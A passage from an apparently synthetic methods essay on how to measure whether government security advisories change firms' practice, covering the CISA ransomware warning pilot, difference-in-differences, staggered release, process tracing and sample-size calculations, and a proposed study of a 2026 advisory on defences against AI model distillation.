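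A public report, unlike a private notice, can also put outside pressure on firms. But the publicity that reduced spam named the firms with poor records, while most government assessments name the attacker and not the badly protected firms, so they don't expose careless firms to embarrassment. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was closer to the spam rankings because it named the weak product.

In a 2022 law, Congress required CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to run a ransomware warning pilot, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. CISA looks for internet-facing machines with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use, and its regional staff phone or email the owners. They tell the owners the device's make and model, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to deal with it, according to CISA's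 *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*.

In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 of these notices. In 852 cases, or 49 percent, the owner then updated the device, protected it in another way or took it offline, according to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*. That rate is higher than in the 2016 trials, and a phone call from an official may well be more persuasive than an email from a university. But CISA reported no control group. The notices added about 5 of the 49 percentage points if they accounted for the same share of repairs as in the WordPress trial, and about 40 if they accounted for the same share as with the site-specific flaws.

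CISA could narrow this range with little extra work. Its staff cannot phone every owner at once, so they could call in random order and compare the owners they have reached with those still on the list. The Heartbleed researchers learned a great deal from a nine-day delay. Calling in random order would not delay warnings any longer than the staff's workload already does.

### Before-and-after series

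When an agency publishes a report to everyone at once, researchers have no group without the report to use for comparison. They might instead track firms' practice for months before and after publication and look for a sudden change. They need the same measure throughout, such as the share of machines with a particular fix, and enough observations from before publication to show how fast that share was already growing.

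The WordPress trial shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. More than 23 percent of the control sites, which received no notice, lost their flaws within a month. Stock and colleagues called this "natural decay". Most of it happened because site owners installed a newer version of WordPress, switched to other software or took their sites offline. Without the control group, the notices would have seemed ten times as effective as they were.

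Agencies also tend to warn when a problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad month tends to come before a better one. In the spam study, the heaviest senders improved over the following six months, while firms that had sent little or none got worse. Some of this change would happen if each firm's spam only varied randomly around its usual level. The researchers thought that news of large data breaches had also made organisations more careful. An unexpected break in a long, steady trend is better evidence than a fall from a peak, but the attack that prompted the warning may still have caused the break.

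### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can improve on a single series by adding firms that did not receive the warning. If W₁ and W₂ are the shares of warned firms that had the defence before and after, and U₁ and U₂ are the same shares for unwarned firms, the estimate is

effect = (W₂ − W₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Suppose the share of warned firms with a defence rises from 30 to 55 percent, while the share of unwarned firms rises from 20 to 30 percent:

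(55 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 25 − 10 = 15 points

The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be on parallel paths, meaning that the warned firms would also have gained 10 points without the warning. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups were improving at the same rate in earlier months. If the warned firms had already been gaining 20 points every six months while the others gained 10, the warning probably added only 5 points.

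This design is difficult to use with a public report because firms outside the intended audience can also read it. If they act on it, U₂ rises and the estimate is too low. The design works best when advice covers some of a firm's activities but not others. For example, EASA's bulletins applied to an Asian airline's flights to Frankfurt but not to its flights to London, and flight tracks recorded both. If firms saw a draft during private consultation, they may have acted before publication, and researchers would then include the effect in W₁ and miss it.

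### Staggered release

An agency that can warn firms privately could do so in waves, so that every firm eventually gets the warning. Firms in later waves serve as the comparison group until they are warned, as the second half of the contacts did in the Heartbleed trial. If the agency assigns firms to waves at random, the firms in each wave should be alike on average.

The gap between waves has to be longer than firms take to respond. The nine-day gap in the Heartbleed trial was long enough for a software update but would be too short for a change to how a company trains its models. The design also fails if firms in the first wave tell the others about the warning, which a government may want them to do. Once the last wave has received the warning, there is no unwarned group left for comparison. The Heartbleed trial therefore shows that an email made contacts act sooner, but not whether they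 would eventually have reached 57 percent without one.

If an agency warns firms in order of urgency, the first firms warned are probably those in most danger, and the selection effect returns. Researchers also must not use firms warned earlier as the comparison for firms warned later, because the earlier firms may still be improving in response to the warning, which would hide part of its effect on the later ones.

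### Warned and unwarned threats

Researchers can compare one firm's defences against two threats, only one of which the assessment warned about, instead of comparing different firms. This holds constant the firm's budget, staff and general attitude to security. The two defences must be similar, and the test fails if the warned threat would have received more attention even without the warning. This is the main objection to attributing Bitsight's gap between listed and unlisted flaws to CISA's catalogue.

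The comparison improves if officials record the threats they nearly warned about, as CISA does with some exploited flaws, because those threats most resemble the ones they did warn about. An agency with several equally urgent drafts could also choose at random which to publish first.

Firms may move engineers between the threat an assessment names and the threat used for comparison. If a warning leads a firm to finish two extra defences against the named threat and abandon two against the other, the comparison shows a gap of four defences. Researchers should therefore report the change for each threat as well as the gap.

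### Covert compliance tests

Testers can pose as the customer or criminal that the assessment describes and record what the firm does. These tests measure conduct directly, so they don't rely on the firm's honesty. But a single round of tests, such as the MIT team's orders of 1918 influenza fragments, cannot show whether guidance changed what firms do.

A better design would send matched orders before and after publication, randomly vary which supplier gets which order, and include some orders that the guidance does not cover. Testers need legal permission and a safe substitute for the dangerous item. They may also upset the firms they test. On the second day of Stock and colleagues' trial, one hosting company threatened to sue their university unless they stopped checking its network. The test can be lawful and realistic if a senior manager consents but the screening staff don't know about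 it. Testers can still spoil later rounds if the staff recognise them or if the first round alerts the company to a weakness.

### Tracing a decision through dated records

When studying only one or two firms, researchers can use process tracing, which means reconstructing how a decision came about. The useful records are those written at the time for another purpose, such as emails forwarding the assessment, engineering tickets, budget requests, minutes and code changes. Together, they can show whether a firm completed each step from receiving the assessment to implementing changes, as such records did for Equifax.

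How much a record proves depends on how likely it would be to exist if the assessment had made no difference. Suppose researchers start with even odds that an advisory caused a change. They find a budget memo that cites it. They think such a memo would turn up in 80 percent of cases where the advisory was the cause, and in 40 percent of cases where managers had already decided and wanted official support:

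odds = (1 ÷ 1) × (0.80 ÷ 0.40) = 2 to 1

The memo raises the probability from 50 to only 67 percent. A ticket showing that engineers finished the same work before any official contacted the company would be far more decisive, because the advisory could not have caused that work.

Process tracing fails when a firm chooses which records to show. Companies that want to look responsible will share memos that praised the advisory, and their lawyers may have discouraged staff from writing ones that dismissed it. Researchers need the full set of tickets for a period, including those for defences the company considered and rejected. They should also look for other causes of any change, such as an attack or a large customer's demand in the same week.

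### What surveys can and cannot measure

Surveys are a reasonable way to measure uptake, because security managers can usually say whether they read an advisory, where they got it and whom they sent it to. Tufts University researchers, for example, have asked people who manage computer security where they get threat information and how useful they find each source.

The same manager may wrongly believe the defence is in place, as Equifax's staff did. She may also have reason to exaggerate, like the utilities surveyed in 2013. He et al. measured organisations' spam from outside, partly to avoid dishonest answers, low response rates and organisations' misunderstanding of their own security.

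A survey is even less suited to showing cause. People asked whether an advisory led them to change anything have to say what they would have done without it, and they cannot observe that any better than researchers can. Interviews are still useful for explaining a result established by other data. Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025) describes interviews with 24 hosting providers, most of which said they regularly received notices about flaws and that the notices usually reached the right inbox. Yet owners fix only 20 to 30 percent of the flaws. For hosting companies, at least, the obstacle seems to come after the notice arrives, which researchers could not have learned by only counting repairs.

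Measuring implementation also means measuring each recommendation separately. After Heartbleed, specialists advised websites to update their software and replace the digital certificates that attackers might have compromised. About 73 percent of the machines vulnerable on 9 April were updated within a month, but only 10 percent of the vulnerable popular websites had replaced their certificates. Some of those had reused the same secret key, so the new certificates gave them no protection. A single survey question about whether a website had dealt with Heartbleed would not have distinguished between these responses.

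### How many firms a trial needs

Suppose that 25 percent of firms fix a flaw without a notice and researchers hope a notice will raise this to 35 percent. They want 80 percent power, meaning that if the rise is real they will detect it in four trials out of five. They also want to test at the 5 percent level, so that if the notice does nothing they will wrongly report an effect in only one trial out of 20. The number of firms needed in each group is approximately

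n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is the value for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 is the value for 80 percent power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 325

The trial needs about 325 firms per group, or 650 in all. Halving the difference between the two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of firms needed. Researchers would need about 4,600 sites per group to detect the rise from 23.3 to 25.8 percent in the WordPress trial. CISA sent 1,754 notices in 2023. If it had split the owners into two equal groups, it could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points.

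The formula assumes that firms act independently. In the WordPress trial, one administrator who heard about a flaw in one site also fixed the others they managed, some of which may have been in the control group. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning owners, rather than individual websites or machines, to groups.

Power companies, airlines and users of ordinary software are numerous enough for such a trial, but leading AI developers are not. Suppose there are six, and an agency randomly chooses three to receive a private assessment. The number of ways to choose them is

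6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

If the assessment has no effect, each developer would have done the same in either group, and all 20 ways to choose the three warned developers were equally likely. Researchers can therefore count how many of the 20 would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed. The best result is that each of the three warned developers improves more than any of the other three. Only one of the 20 choices gives that result, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test.

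The p-value rises above its minimum of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, if even one unwarned developer adds more defences than a warned one. Suppose the three warned developers add 8, 6 and 4 new defences, and the other three add 5, 2 and 1. The warned group's total is 18, but choosing the developers that added 8, 6 and 5 would give 19. Two of the 20 possible choices therefore total at least 18, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10, although the warned developers added more than twice as many defences as the others. Collecting thousands of log entries from each developer would measure its conduct more precisely but would not add to the 20 choices.

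An agency could learn more from the same six developers by randomising more than once. Briefing them one at a time in random order would allow 720 possible orders. With three separate recommendations, the agency could draw lots for each to decide which three developers hear it first, which would allow 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, possible combinations. Both designs require developers not to share the briefings with each other for a while. That would be hard to justify for a threat like distillation, where the agencies want companies to share what they know.

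### A feasible study of the distillation advisory

The NSA, CISA and the FBI released their distillation advisory to everyone on 8 September 2026, so nobody can run a randomised trial of it. Researchers could still learn a good deal by comparing recommended and unrecommended defences and examining dated records from each developer.

Researchers should publicly register their predictions before they see any company data, including the measures they will use and the smallest change they will count. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they chose their statistical test after the experiment, which could have biased their results. The temptation to choose measures after seeing the data would be stronger here, because each developer has dozens of defences and some are bound to have changed in the weeks after an assessment was published.

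Next comes a dated baseline for each recommendation, with a similar practice that the agencies did not recommend as its comparison:

| Recommendation | Baseline to reconstruct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalous use | The detection rules in force on each date | Rules for signs of abuse that the agencies did not list |
| Share intelligence | The reports sent to other companies each month | Reports about unrelated threats, such as payment fraud |
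| Alter answers to suspected distillers | Whether such a system was running, and for which accounts | Charging for blocked requests |

The baseline should go back at least to January 2026, because officials may have briefed companies months before publishing. If researchers took the baseline on 7 September, they would mistake any response to those briefings for existing practice. The agencies would have to tell researchers when they first discussed each recommendation with each company, and which company, if any, had suggested it. Researchers could then estimate the effects of the private contact and the publication separately.

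The volume of data that distillers extract would be a poor main measure, because it depends on what the distillers are doing that month. Developers could instead rerun a fixed sample of past traffic through their detection software as it stood in January, on 7 September and three months later. The traffic would be identical each time, so any change in what the software caught would come from the software. Suppose it caught 40 percent of accounts with the listed signs in September and 70 percent in December, while its rate for accounts with unlisted signs rose from 35 to 50 percent:

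(70 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 15 points

The 15 points would be consistent with an effect of the advisory if the two rates had risen together between January and September. Researchers would also have to check that the unlisted signs were not harder to detect.

Independent access is the hardest part to arrange. Developers will not publish their detection rules, and they are right to worry that distillers would read them. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the logs, code history and tickets inside each company, then publish only the month in which each type of defence began and whether the records mention the advisory. The auditor would have to choose the samples, because if the companies chose them, the study would have little more value than their own announcements.

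The study should include cloud platforms and API aggregators, since they had less reason than developers to act before September and there are more of them. Records showing that the advisory led them to start reporting suspicious customers would be the strongest evidence the study is likely to produce that the advisory changed practice.

When they register the study, the researchers should list the results that would count against an effect. Developers may have finished or approved the recommended defences before officials first raised them. Recommended defences may have advanced no faster than the comparisons, which would suggest a general increase in security work. The companies' records may not mention the advisory before the relevant decisions, or may show that a particular attack led to each decision. Cloud platforms and aggregators may have carried on as before. If the auditor finds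 all of this at every company, the researchers should report that the advisory did not measurably change practice, even if every company says it welcomed the advice.
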